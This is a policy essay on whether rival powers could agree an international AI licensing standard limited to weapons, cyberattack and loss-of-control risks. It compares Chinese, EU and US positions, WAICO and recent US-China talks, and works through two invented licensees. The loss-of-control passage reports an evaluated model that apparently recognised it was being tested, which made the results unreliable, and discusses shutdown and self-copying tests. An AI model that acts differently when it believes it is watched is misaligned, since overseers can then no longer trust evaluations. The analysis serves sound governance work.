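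Officials who disagree about almost everything else could sign the same rule against helping people make pathogens. A Chinese official might value it because an epidemic would threaten social stability, and a European official because everyone has a right to life.

Rawls was less hopeful about agreements that rest only on self-interest. *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) calls such an agreement "a mere modus vivendi", which depends on lucky circumstances and cannot be stable. An AI agreement between rivals might well be of this kind. A government that accepted limits on hacking only because its rival was ahead would have less reason to keep them once it caught up. A limit on pathogens should last longer, because no government can count on an outbreak stopping at its border, whichever country has the better models. Rawls was also writing about citizens of one constitutional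 democracy, who share courts and a government. Rival states share neither, so his theory only partly supports agreements between them.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they turn to something more particular. Sunstein argued in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1996) that this also happens well outside the courts. Negotiators who could not agree on whether safety includes social stability could use the same method and ask instead whether a model should give a stranger working instructions for a nerve agent.

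People can agree on an abstract phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gave "freedom of speech" as an example and considered such phrases crucial to writing constitutions. "Catastrophic risk" could easily become one of them. That would be enough for a summit declaration, but a licensing official has to know which test a model must pass and what counts as failing.

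*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy, proposing that researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, cooperate with those who worry about much more powerful future systems. That is easier than reconciling rival states, since both groups already wanted responsible AI policy. But the paper's two conditions for such an agreement are useful here. The underlying disagreement must be one that nobody can settle soon, and the practical problem must be urgent. The dispute over political content clearly meets the first condition. Governments may disagree about the second, since the Chinese think tank CAICT judged in 2025 that loss of control was unlikely in the near term.

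Stix and Maas acknowledged that this kind of agreement can break down suddenly when a new question comes up, because the parties never examine where their agreement ends. It is a stopgap, and it may delay a discussion that would have produced a better policy. It can also turn into vague principles. They gave a certification scheme with named safety tests as an example of a real agreement, and a promise that developers will "ensure responsible AI development" as an example of an empty one.

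ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, applied both theories to East and West. They pointed out that many international agreements, including the treaty banning nuclear weapons, would have been impossible if states had needed to agree on ethics first. They also used the philosopher Charles Taylor's example that Western and Buddhist traditions differ on how important the individual is in the universe, but people in both have found grounds for the same human rights.

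Critics have argued that rules with several different justifications are fragile or too "thin" to mean anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that such rules should be more robust, because people can defend them from several points of view. This is a good answer to the worry that states will stop wanting the rule, but it does not address the worry that they will cheat. The United States and China could each have good reasons to forbid AI models from helping with pathogens and still not believe each other's test results.

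### From an agreement to a licence

One answer to this mistrust is the plan by Trager and colleagues for an international organisation that certifies states rather than companies. They sketched three kinds of licence that the organisation could require each state to issue:

- *For a model.* A developer would need a licence to train and deploy a model that used more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations. It would describe the data, the training method and the hardware to its regulator in advance, and the regulator would be able to check that the training had run on that hardware.
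- *For a company.* The developer would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules on earlier models.
- *For a data centre.* Any centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need a licence, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

The suggested threshold for models is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. The data-centre licence would be especially useful in China, because it would cover developers that the filing system misses. Each country could choose how to put the rules into law.

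Chinese aviation law already recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences that meet the international minimum. The US Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, assesses for itself whether other countries oversee their airlines properly, and can ban the airlines of those that don't. Rival AI powers would probably want to combine these approaches by accepting each other's licences by default while keeping the right to examine how the other side issued them.

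Enforcement would be harder to agree on. In the strongest version of the plan, a state could keep its certificate only if its own laws restricted AI trade with uncertified states. Violators would then face penalties automatically unless governments changed their laws. But Trager and colleagues admitted the arrangement might break down if one or two large markets left.

They also expected certification to be necessary for buying advanced chips but not sufficient. The United States could still refuse to sell to China even if China met every requirement, which would remove one of China's main reasons to join. But both countries could expect real influence over the organisation if it copied the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves board seats for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology.

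### What researchers from both sides already agree on

In May 2026, AI researchers met in Singapore to agree on what safety research the world most needs. The result, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The Chinese contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Ant Group and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also had staff there, as did the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute.

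No one from the US government, the CAC or TC260 is on the list of contributors, and neither is anyone from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which make some of the strongest open models. Everyone contributed as an individual, and the text describes itself as "not a policy document". It is therefore good evidence of what experts can agree on, but only weak evidence of what their governments would sign.

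The experts agreed on much of what a standard covering only catastrophic risk would need. They want harder tests of hacking ability and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. They also want studies of how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and clear red lines for models that undermine human control.

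Their advice to policymakers covers seven areas, including child sexual abuse images and harm to users' mental health, but not prohibited political speech. Researchers from China and the West can therefore agree on some risks that a standard covering only catastrophic risk would leave out.

The research priorities are tasks that nobody yet knows how to do well. The contributors agreed that thresholds are necessary but did not set any, and Casper and Mindermann reported that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced models. It listed Chinese, European and American guidance among several concurrent efforts, and warned that without coordination they could cause confusion about which rules apply where. The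 paper was itself partly an international effort, since one co-author works at Concordia AI in Beijing.

### Two invented licensees

Suppose two invented companies apply for licences. Marlow, in California, keeps its model's weights on its own servers and sells access. Yunhe, in Hangzhou, wants to publish its model's weights for anyone to download. The two models are equally capable, and each company's home government tests its model under the common rules.

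| Clause | What the company must show | Most sensitive information | Who finds it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons assistance | The model adds little to a novice's ability to make a chemical or biological weapon | Test questions and experts' marks | Yunhe |
| Cyberattack | Users cannot get the model to carry out a large attack | Ways to draw out the model's best performance | Yunhe |
| Loss of control | The model accepts correction and shutdown | How the company trains, monitors and uses the model | Marlow, unless developers must be able to shut down every copy |
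| Protection of weights and incident reporting | Thieves cannot take unreleased weights, and serious incidents reach the regulator | Security arrangements | Marlow for security, Yunhe for reporting |

For the weapons clause, assessors would run an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. Volunteers with basic scientific training would attempt harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a weapon, half with the model and half with only the internet. Suppose 5% of the volunteers without a model succeed, and the standard allows no more than 10% to succeed with one. Marlow's safeguards block most dangerous questions, so only 6% of its volunteers succeed, and Marlow passes.

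Yunhe's model may have safeguards as good as Marlow's, but anyone who downloads it can remove them. Assessors would therefore have to retrain a copy to be harmful and test that, as the Singapore Consensus recommends for all open models. If 20% of the volunteers succeed with that copy, Yunhe fails, although Marlow's model might do just as badly without its safeguards.

Yunhe's best chance would be to keep weapons research out of the training data, a safeguard that Casper and Mindermann consider the hardest to remove after release. Marlow would lose its advantage if somebody stole its weights, so the weapons clause is of little use unless the company also protects the weights.

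The study would need more than 400 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual level of statistical significance. Government laboratories would probably run it, because the questions and the experts' marks show which steps of making a weapon are hardest. A government could brief only the head of the international organisation and a few trusted staff, as states do when they share intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The organisation's other members would then have to accept a conclusion without seeing most of the evidence.

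Testing hacking ability would require much less trust between rivals. Both governments could have each model attack the same simulated company network, much as American and British evaluators did with Kimi K3, and compare scores. Once Yunhe published its model, American evaluators could download it and check the Chinese result without needing permission, but Chinese evaluators could test Marlow's model only through its public service or by special arrangement.

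The network should be invented, because a realistic test might reveal too much about a real one. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, noted that estimating the danger to a country's own digital infrastructure may require knowing that infrastructure in detail. Testers' methods are sensitive too. Evaluators once found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers later built the instruction into their products. If American testers found a similar trick for hacking and shared it, Chinese developers might use it to make their models better at hacking.

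Yunhe would struggle to meet the cyber clause because it cannot control downloaded copies of its model, whereas Marlow can check its customers' identities, close suspicious accounts and improve its safeguards quickly. Judging by Moonshot's results, removing hacking material from Yunhe's training data would probably help only a little. The standard could also let Yunhe comply by withholding the model until defenders had used it to find and repair flaws in important software. Z.ai set a modest precedent when it tested GLM-5.3 with security partners for two weeks before releasing it.

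The loss-of-control clause has the weakest tests. Assessors could tell a model to stop halfway through a task, or give it a chance to copy itself to another computer. But models sometimes detect that they are being tested. When Apollo Research evaluated Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided the results were not reliable evidence of how the model would behave outside a test. Casper and Mindermann, who describe the case, call assessing loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

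Assessors would therefore have to examine how the company monitors and stops its model, as well as the model's test scores. Marlow would dislike this because the assessors would need the model's private reasoning, the company's logs and records of how its staff use the model for research, all of which could help a competitor. Realistically, only the American regulator could see this material. Yunhe would have to open similar records, but it has fewer secrets to protect because it plans to give the finished model away.

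The wording of the shutdown clause could decide whether Yunhe can be licensed. If a developer must be able to shut its model down, no regulator could license an open model, because the developer cannot shut down copies that other people run. If the clause requires only that whoever runs a copy can shut it down, Yunhe could qualify. China would almost certainly insist on the second wording, and American companies that publish open models would have reason to support it.

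Marlow must guard its weights for as long as the model is dangerous, while Yunhe must guard its own only until it publishes them. Bucknall and colleagues thought that rivals could write common security standards and develop ways for outsiders to confirm that protections were in place without seeing the weights. The standards would have to stay general, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. One of the most likely thieves of Marlow's weights is a foreign intelligence service, possibly that of another member state.

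Incident reporting is easier for Marlow, which can see how customers use its model. Yunhe can monitor its own chatbot but not the downloaded copies, so it might learn of a serious attack from the news. The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident and on rules for who receives which details. Bucknall and colleagues listed such rules among the more promising subjects for cooperation, since rivals can write them without sharing much sensitive knowledge.

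The standard would set the same rules for both companies but be harder on Yunhe. Since Chinese companies make the best open models, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether it was aimed at them.

### Would the standard stay limited to catastrophe?

Governments might interpret "catastrophe" too broadly. The Chinese government might argue that a model had caused a catastrophe by helping people organise mass protests, and an American administration might say the same about a model used for foreign propaganda before an election. A threshold based only on damage would make such arguments easy, because a long general strike can cost more than the $1 billion threshold in California's law.

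Negotiators could guard against this by defining both the amount of harm and how it comes about. Deaths and damage would count only if they resulted from a weapon, a cyberattack or a system outside human control. A workers' strike that began with a leaflet written by a chatbot would fall outside the standard, however much it cost. China could still treat the leaflet as catastrophic domestically, but the standard would not require other states to act.

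The members would also have to control later changes, since political offences came back into the UN cybercrime treaty through its rules on sharing evidence. They could require unanimous consent before adding a new kind of harm. But a single government could then block the addition of a real new danger.

It would be harder to stop a government from making the catastrophic licence depend on political content. The CAC might refuse to consider any developer whose chatbot had failed the filing tests. China would then agree with other countries on a standard covering only catastrophic risk, but apply it at home together with political tests. A separate office and certificate would help, though the CAC would probably keep some influence over both.

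If China refused to license a safe model for political reasons, the developer and its users would suffer, but nobody abroad would be in more danger. The danger to other countries comes when a regulator approves a hazardous model because its maker is politically loyal or economically important, which could happen in Washington as well as in Beijing. International inspectors could therefore examine a sample of approvals and leave refusals alone.

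### Protectionism and dangerous knowledge

Requirements that countries add to the common standard could become trade barriers. China could reject a licensed American model because of its content, and the United States could ban a licensed Chinese one on national security grounds. If every government did this, a licence would be of little use outside the country that issued it.

International standards do not always prevent favouritism. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to stop them favouring their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors promoted telecommunications standards that benefited them, then used these rules to justify imposing the standards on foreign companies. They also say that such misuse is the exception, and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

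A licensing standard could borrow a rule from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment. The commission's testing bodies review each other's work, and countries may not repeat tests another body has already done. Trager and colleagues explain that this keeps governments from making the process more burdensome or political. Under a similar rule, China could examine how American regulators did their work but could not make Marlow take the hacking test again under another name. It could still ban Marlow's chatbot for political reasons, as long as it did not present the ban as protection against catastrophe.

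Shared tests could also spread the knowledge they are meant to restrict. Bucknall and colleagues examined four risks of doing safety research with a rival: it may advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or let a hostile partner do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They judged joint work on evaluations riskier than joint work on common procedures or on ways to verify each other's claims. A good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen would also help someone trying to build such a model measure their progress.

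Governments could reduce this danger by sharing the rules of a test but not its contents. They might agree on how many attempts testers make, what expertise testers need and what result counts as a failure, while each wrote its own biology questions. A government that wanted to protect its companies could then write easy questions. Outside evaluators could catch this by running their own questions on a secure system that hides the model's weights from them and the questions from the developer. Casper and Mindermann reported that secure systems for outside testing are known to be possible, but that engineers still have to build efficient ones and researchers still have to work out how much access each test requires.

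Rivals shared limited knowledge of this kind during and after the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. The Open Skies Treaty later let members fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Governments could probably limit what a hacking test reveals in a similar way, by running it on an invented network. It would be harder to limit what a biology test reveals, because the questions themselves are sensitive.

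## What would each side give up by leaving everything else out?

The parties would give up foreign support more than domestic power. A standard covering only catastrophic risk would leave the EU's AI Act, China's filing system and the American order on "woke AI" in force. But each government would lose a chance to write its other concerns into rules that bind everyone else. Some people would lose more than any of these governments, because their own country's laws do little to protect them.

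### The European Union

The EU would keep its powers over the European market but lose influence elsewhere. It has long hoped that other countries will copy its technology laws, as many did with its data protection rules. An international standard that covered pathogens but not discrimination would give those countries a shorter set of rules to copy instead.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, thinks the EU already faces competition for this influence. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, he pointed to Serbia, a founding member of China's new AI organisation. Serbia is also a candidate to join the EU, which would require it to adopt the AI Act.

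The EU would probably lose the most from leaving out manipulation, because European law is weakest when the harm comes from abroad. If campaigners outside Europe used an open model to mislead European voters, the EU could do little by threatening to take the model off the market.

Discrimination looks easier to include. China's generative AI standard lists nine kinds of it, and TC260 warns in version 3.0 of its framework that developers can build bias into an algorithm deliberately or by accident. The EU might find the current American administration harder to persuade, since its order on "woke AI" treats concepts such as unconscious bias as part of the problem. Europe and China worry about different cases, however. Chinese assessors look for discriminatory statements in a chatbot's answers, while the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover software that helps decide who gets a job or a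 loan.

### The United States

The United States would lose a forum for objecting when Chinese companies export censored models. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, warned that a Chinese language model might automatically censor material on subjects such as the right to protest, wherever people used it. American agencies could refuse to buy the model, and CAISI could publish a score for its political answers, but neither step would do much for users in other countries.

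The Trump administration has shown little interest in such forums. At the start of 2026 it left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. Basu reported that it has also cut money and staff for cyber diplomacy at the State Department. The administration would therefore give up little that it uses now. A later administration might feel the loss more, since international standards can outlast the governments that negotiate them.

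Washington would probably care more about its freedom to restrict technology. It can now withhold chips from China for military or commercial reasons unrelated to AI safety. It would lose most of that freedom if the standard entitled every certified country to buy advanced chips, but Trager and colleagues' plan includes no such right.

The leverage also has a drawback. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, observed that America's rapidly changing policies, including its brief export controls on Anthropic's models, may make China look like the more predictable partner. A rule that made American restrictions more predictable could therefore help American companies win foreign customers, even if officials disliked the rule.

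### China

China could keep its content rules at home, but it would not get other countries to recognise content security as part of safety. It has accepted less than it wanted before, in both the UN's cyber norms and the cybercrime treaty.

Chinese officials might also interpret the agreed wording differently. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China, "human control" of AI effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the CAC. If so, the government could sign a rule on human control and present it at home as support for the Party's authority over AI. The other members would not have to accept that interpretation if the standard defined "human control".

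China would find it harder to defend its claim that export controls are a safety problem, because it now has export controls of its own. On October 16, the Chinese commerce ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The ministry took comments until November 15. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer any of these technologies abroad.

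In an interview carried by ifeng, the ministry's spokesperson said the list targeted no particular country and followed normal international practice, since all major economies restrict such technologies to some degree. American officials defend their chip controls in much the same way. China can still distinguish between keeping malware tools from criminals and keeping chips from a whole country's industry, but it can no longer easily argue that export controls in general are bad for safety.

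Limits on open models could weaken China's influence abroad. Chatham House described Chinese AI diplomacy as based partly on powerful, cheap models that anyone can download, and reported nearly a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. The economist Alicia García Herrero told CEIAS that China wants open models to become the global default. But she also pointed out that open release makes it very hard for developers to charge a lasting premium. A limit on releasing the most dangerous models might therefore help some companies make money while reducing the government's influence.

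The size of this loss depends on what China would have allowed anyway, which is uncertain:

- *Evidence for openness.* Under the proposed export rules, companies that publish restricted AI technology as open source would get almost automatic permission, Xinhua reported, and technology that is already public would need none. In late October, state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.
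- *Evidence for control.* Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models.

Graham Webster noted in Tech Policy Press in August that President Xi, speaking at the Shanghai AI conference in July, called for openness and then immediately for security and control. Webster concluded that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance the two. But its proposed ban on exporting AI that generates malware suggests that it accepts some limit on sharing. China would more easily accept an international rule that blocked only models that failed a weapons or hacking test than a rule against open models in general.

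### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up an international organisation for many of the subjects that a narrow standard would leave out. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

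Any state can join WAICO. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* listed 37 members in August, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They included Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, as well as Belarus, Georgia and Serbia in Europe. The list did not include the United States, Britain, India, Japan or any EU member state. A Chinese research centre estimated that the members covered nearly half of the world's land and population, but their populations add up to about 40% of the total.

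WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, and it will have its headquarters in Shanghai. It is independent of the United Nations, as Caixin Global (2026) noted, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. SESEC describes three priorities:

- training people, sharing technology and doing joint research, so that developing countries benefit from AI
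- matching countries that need AI products with those that can supply them, and building open-source projects together
- supporting the UN's work on AI and development

None of these would make WAICO a licensing body. Its aims include reducing risks and promoting trustworthy AI, but Blablová observed that it treats safety and governance largely as spreading AI capabilities to countries that lack them. Blablová thought that so far it mostly brings together projects China already had with individual countries. Xi has promised training and new cooperation centres, and Chatham House put the number of training places at about 5,000.

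Joining WAICO could also give a country better access to Chinese technology, which a safety standard would not offer. The Chinese commerce ministry has promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that help WAICO members build capacity, Xinhua reported. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a country that failed to get certified could lose access to AI technology.

### What developing countries would lose

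A standard covering only catastrophic risk would offer developing countries no computing power, training or money. A country with no advanced AI company of its own might still have to set up a regulator just to keep buying chips. Strict rules on open models could also deprive its universities and small businesses of models they can run cheaply and adapt to local languages.

Poorer countries still have a good reason to want such a standard. A pandemic or a large cyberattack could hurt them badly, because many have weak health systems and few people to repair damaged networks. They would benefit from tests they could not afford to run themselves. They might reasonably ask for something in return, such as simplified certification for states without frontier developers, or money for laboratories and training.

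Their governments do not all share China's view of AI either. Basu found that developing countries had used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing China's wider plans, and that many also saw value in human rights safeguards. The claim that they had not backed China's institutions is now out of date, because Basu wrote in May, before WAICO had any members. But a government can join for the training and still disagree with China about censorship. Georgia, for example, has also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.

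### People harmed in everyday ways

A standard limited to mass harm would not protect the people AI is most likely to harm in any given year. They include job applicants rejected by biased systems, teenagers who become dependent on chatbots, and students whose classmates use a model to make sexual images of them.

National law is usually a better remedy for such harms than an international certificate, since a court can order a company to pay compensation. But a licensing system could indirectly weaken national protection if it took up the time of some of the EU's few model evaluators, leaving fewer to investigate everything else.

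A company might also defend itself in court by saying that it had met the international safety standard, even though assessors had never checked how its chatbot treats children. In the United States, treaties take precedence over state laws, so a carelessly worded agreement might override some of them. Both risks would be smaller if the agreement stated that the licence neither replaces stricter laws nor proves that a product is safe in other ways.

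Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less protection. Chatham House estimated that about 320 million people in China work in the gig economy without employment rights or social welfare, and called AI-induced job losses a possible blind spot for the government. A licence would not help workers displaced by AI, but neither would most of the AI safety rules China or Western governments have today.

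### Would a licence make censorship respectable?

A Chinese chatbot could refuse to discuss the Tiananmen killings and still pass every test for weapons, hacking and loss of control. Its maker could then advertise an international licence that the United States and the European Union recognise. A human rights group could fairly complain that both had lent credibility to a company that censors its users.

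Caster made a similar complaint about WAICO, telling CEIAS that Serbia was "lending early legitimacy" to an organisation built to normalise China's alternative to rights-based rules. Caster argued that institutions can have influence without replacing existing ones, because bringing governments together, training officials and setting technical standards gradually changes what people accept as good practice. Basu likewise wrote that China's diplomacy at the UN helps legitimise its state-centred approach, while its exports increase its material power.

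Neither Caster nor Basu was writing about a joint licence. Their argument applies more strongly to WAICO, because China founded and hosts it, whereas the EU and the United States would help write a common standard. But a licensing organisation would also hold meetings, train inspectors and issue certificates, so it could have some of the same effect.

A licence would probably change little for ordinary software developers, who downloaded Qwen hundreds of millions of times without one. It could matter more to governments, banks and hospitals that need a reason to trust a foreign supplier.

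The usual defence is that rivals have never needed to agree on domestic politics to limit a shared danger. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues supported this point with the treaty banning nuclear weapons. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper published at the University of Cambridge, argues more broadly for cooperation on specific subjects without first requiring "comprehensive agreement on broad principles". It draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. China belongs to neither the OECD nor NATO, so their documents are weak evidence of what it would accept.

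The history of arms control supports the defenders on this point. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences in 1972, while the Soviet government was imprisoning dissidents. The agreements did not stop Americans from objecting, and in 1974 Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on whether it let its citizens emigrate.

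Arms control is an imperfect comparison, though, because those agreements limited weapons that both sides feared, whereas an AI licence would approve a product for public use, including the censorship built into it. Aviation is a closer comparison, because countries accept each other's aircraft certificates without endorsing the governments that issue them. But accepting an aircraft certificate doesn't involve approving a product that refuses to answer questions about history.

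Leaving a practice out of a standard does not usually amount to approving it. Most buyers understand that a food safety certificate is not an endorsement of the wages at the factory. The omission comes much closer to approval when governments lose the ability to object. If every member had to admit every licensed model, the EU would have to let in a chatbot it considered manipulative. Members would be approving only what the assessors tested if they could still keep a model out because of its content.

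Governments could deal with much of the remaining problem by labelling certified models "tested for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control" instead of "licensed as safe", which would be misleading. They could also add a disclaimer to the certificate that nobody had assessed the model's political content, privacy or fairness. China would have its own reason to want this, since it would be recognising licences for American chatbots that criticise the Communist Party. The disclaimer would not completely satisfy critics like Caster, because a company could leave it out of its advertisements unless the rules forbade that.

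### Which exclusions other agreements could soften

Governments could deal with some of the omitted subjects elsewhere, with whichever countries were willing.

| Subject left out | Who would most want it included | What could soften the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | EU | A separate agreement on testing methods, possibly with China |
| Manipulation | EU | A narrow rule against covert foreign campaigns that use fabricated material |
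| Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | Users | The UN cybercrime convention, once it is in force |
| Access and training | Developing countries | WAICO, UN programmes, or money for countries that join the standard |
| Censorship in exported models | United States and EU | National rules that make companies disclose political restrictions |
| Content security | China | National law, and agreements with like-minded states |
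| Export controls | China | A promise to use the standard's own trade penalties only after a proven breach |
| Free release of open models | China and developing countries | Permission to release any model that passes the tests |

Sexual images should be among the easiest subjects to negotiate, because governments already agreed on much of the law in the cybercrime convention. Countries could add common tests for whether a model produces such images, without including those tests in the catastrophic risk licence.

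Censorship and content security are much harder, because what each side would give up by leaving them out protects the other. China could not sign a standard that treated its political controls as a defect, while the United States and probably the EU could not sign one that required them. Any deal would therefore have to leave both subjects out.

Export controls allow more room for compromise, but not much. The United States could promise not to use the standard as an excuse for restricting chips, but it would still have military reasons to restrict them. China would gain protection from false accusations about safety, but no right to buy the chips.

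The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 shows what governments can sometimes achieve by negotiating issues separately. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and Western governments wanted commitments on human rights. All 35 states accepted both in a document that was not legally binding, while the Americans and Soviets negotiated nuclear limits in other talks. The next year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor whether their government complied. The authorities imprisoned many of them, but the dissidents could now cite commitments their own leader had signed.

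## Is the disagreement about safety the real obstacle, or is it rivalry?

Rivalry appears to be a bigger obstacle to a common licensing standard than differing ideas of safety. Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese and American leaders agreed several times that AI carries serious risks and that humans should stay in control of it, but neither government promised the other that it would hold back any model. The Trump administration also objects to international rules on AI in general, so a standard would be hard to reach even if the two governments trusted each other.

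### What each explanation predicts

If differing ideas of safety are the obstacle, negotiators should get stuck on what counts as a risk. Chinese officials would press for rules on political content, and American officials would refuse. States with similar ideas, such as the United States and Britain, should find it much easier to agree on a common standard.

If rivalry is the obstacle, the two governments will probably agree readily on principles and on measures that require little of either, such as a hotline. They will probably refuse anything that means relying on the other's word or giving up an advantage, even when they describe the danger in the same terms.

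If domestic politics were the obstacle instead, we would expect a government whose leaders or legislators dislike binding AI rules to reject them whether allies or rivals propose them, and to shift its position after elections.

Rivalry can block an agreement because neither side trusts the other, or because each would rather win than be safe. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose each government gives a score of 4 to an outcome in which both hold back their most dangerous models, 2 to one in which both race, 0 to holding back alone and 3 to racing alone. Each would then like to hold back, provided the other does too. If *p* is the chance that the other government holds back, holding back is the better choice only when:

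4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3

A government that put the chance at 60% would race, even though both governments would be better off if neither did. Inspections could solve this problem by making each side more confident that the other is holding back.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner would dominate the world economy. Racing then scores 2 + 3*p*, which is higher than 4*p* whatever *p* is. Better information would not help by itself. The governments would also need penalties large enough to deter cheating, or a way to catch a cheat before it got far ahead.

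Both governments in this example have the same idea of safety, and they can still fail to agree.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to a history of the talks from Fudan University in Shanghai. The delegations discussed AI risks and global governance. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on their country's AI industry. The Biden administration never held a second round.

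Both public complaints were about rivalry rather than the definition of safety. The Americans were worried about what China would do with AI, and the Chinese objected to American efforts to stop them from getting it.

Poor preparation may have contributed to the failure in Geneva. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) linked the failure to a poor match between political and technical delegates. They wanted both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts. They also advised keeping export controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. All three are disputes about competitive advantage, so the advice suggests that MacCarthy and Schonander expected rivalry to cause the most trouble.

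The Biden administration, which set up an AI safety institute and issued a reporting order, was about as sympathetic to safety rules as any American government has been, so hostility to AI safety in Washington can hardly explain the result in Geneva.

The two presidents did agree in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* noted that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

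This statement is some evidence that the two countries can agree on the meaning of "human control", at least when the subject is narrow enough. But both governments gave up very little by making it. Neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the statement gave nobody a right to check compliance. Rivals can make such a promise without trusting each other, so it is poor evidence that they could agree to test and license AI models.

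### The Washington summit and its two texts

The talks resumed under President Trump. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how promising the new channels were.

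In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported that Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's top two AI powers. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

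The United States and China published separate accounts of what they had agreed: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
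| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text never uses it. Two months later, Chinese state media still used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's.

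The difference between the two names is probably about branding and doesn't seem to reflect a real dispute over scope. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts, explains that Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI. Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people at almost everything, and a dialogue about superintelligence in that sense could leave out an ordinary agent that wiped the records of a hundred hospitals.

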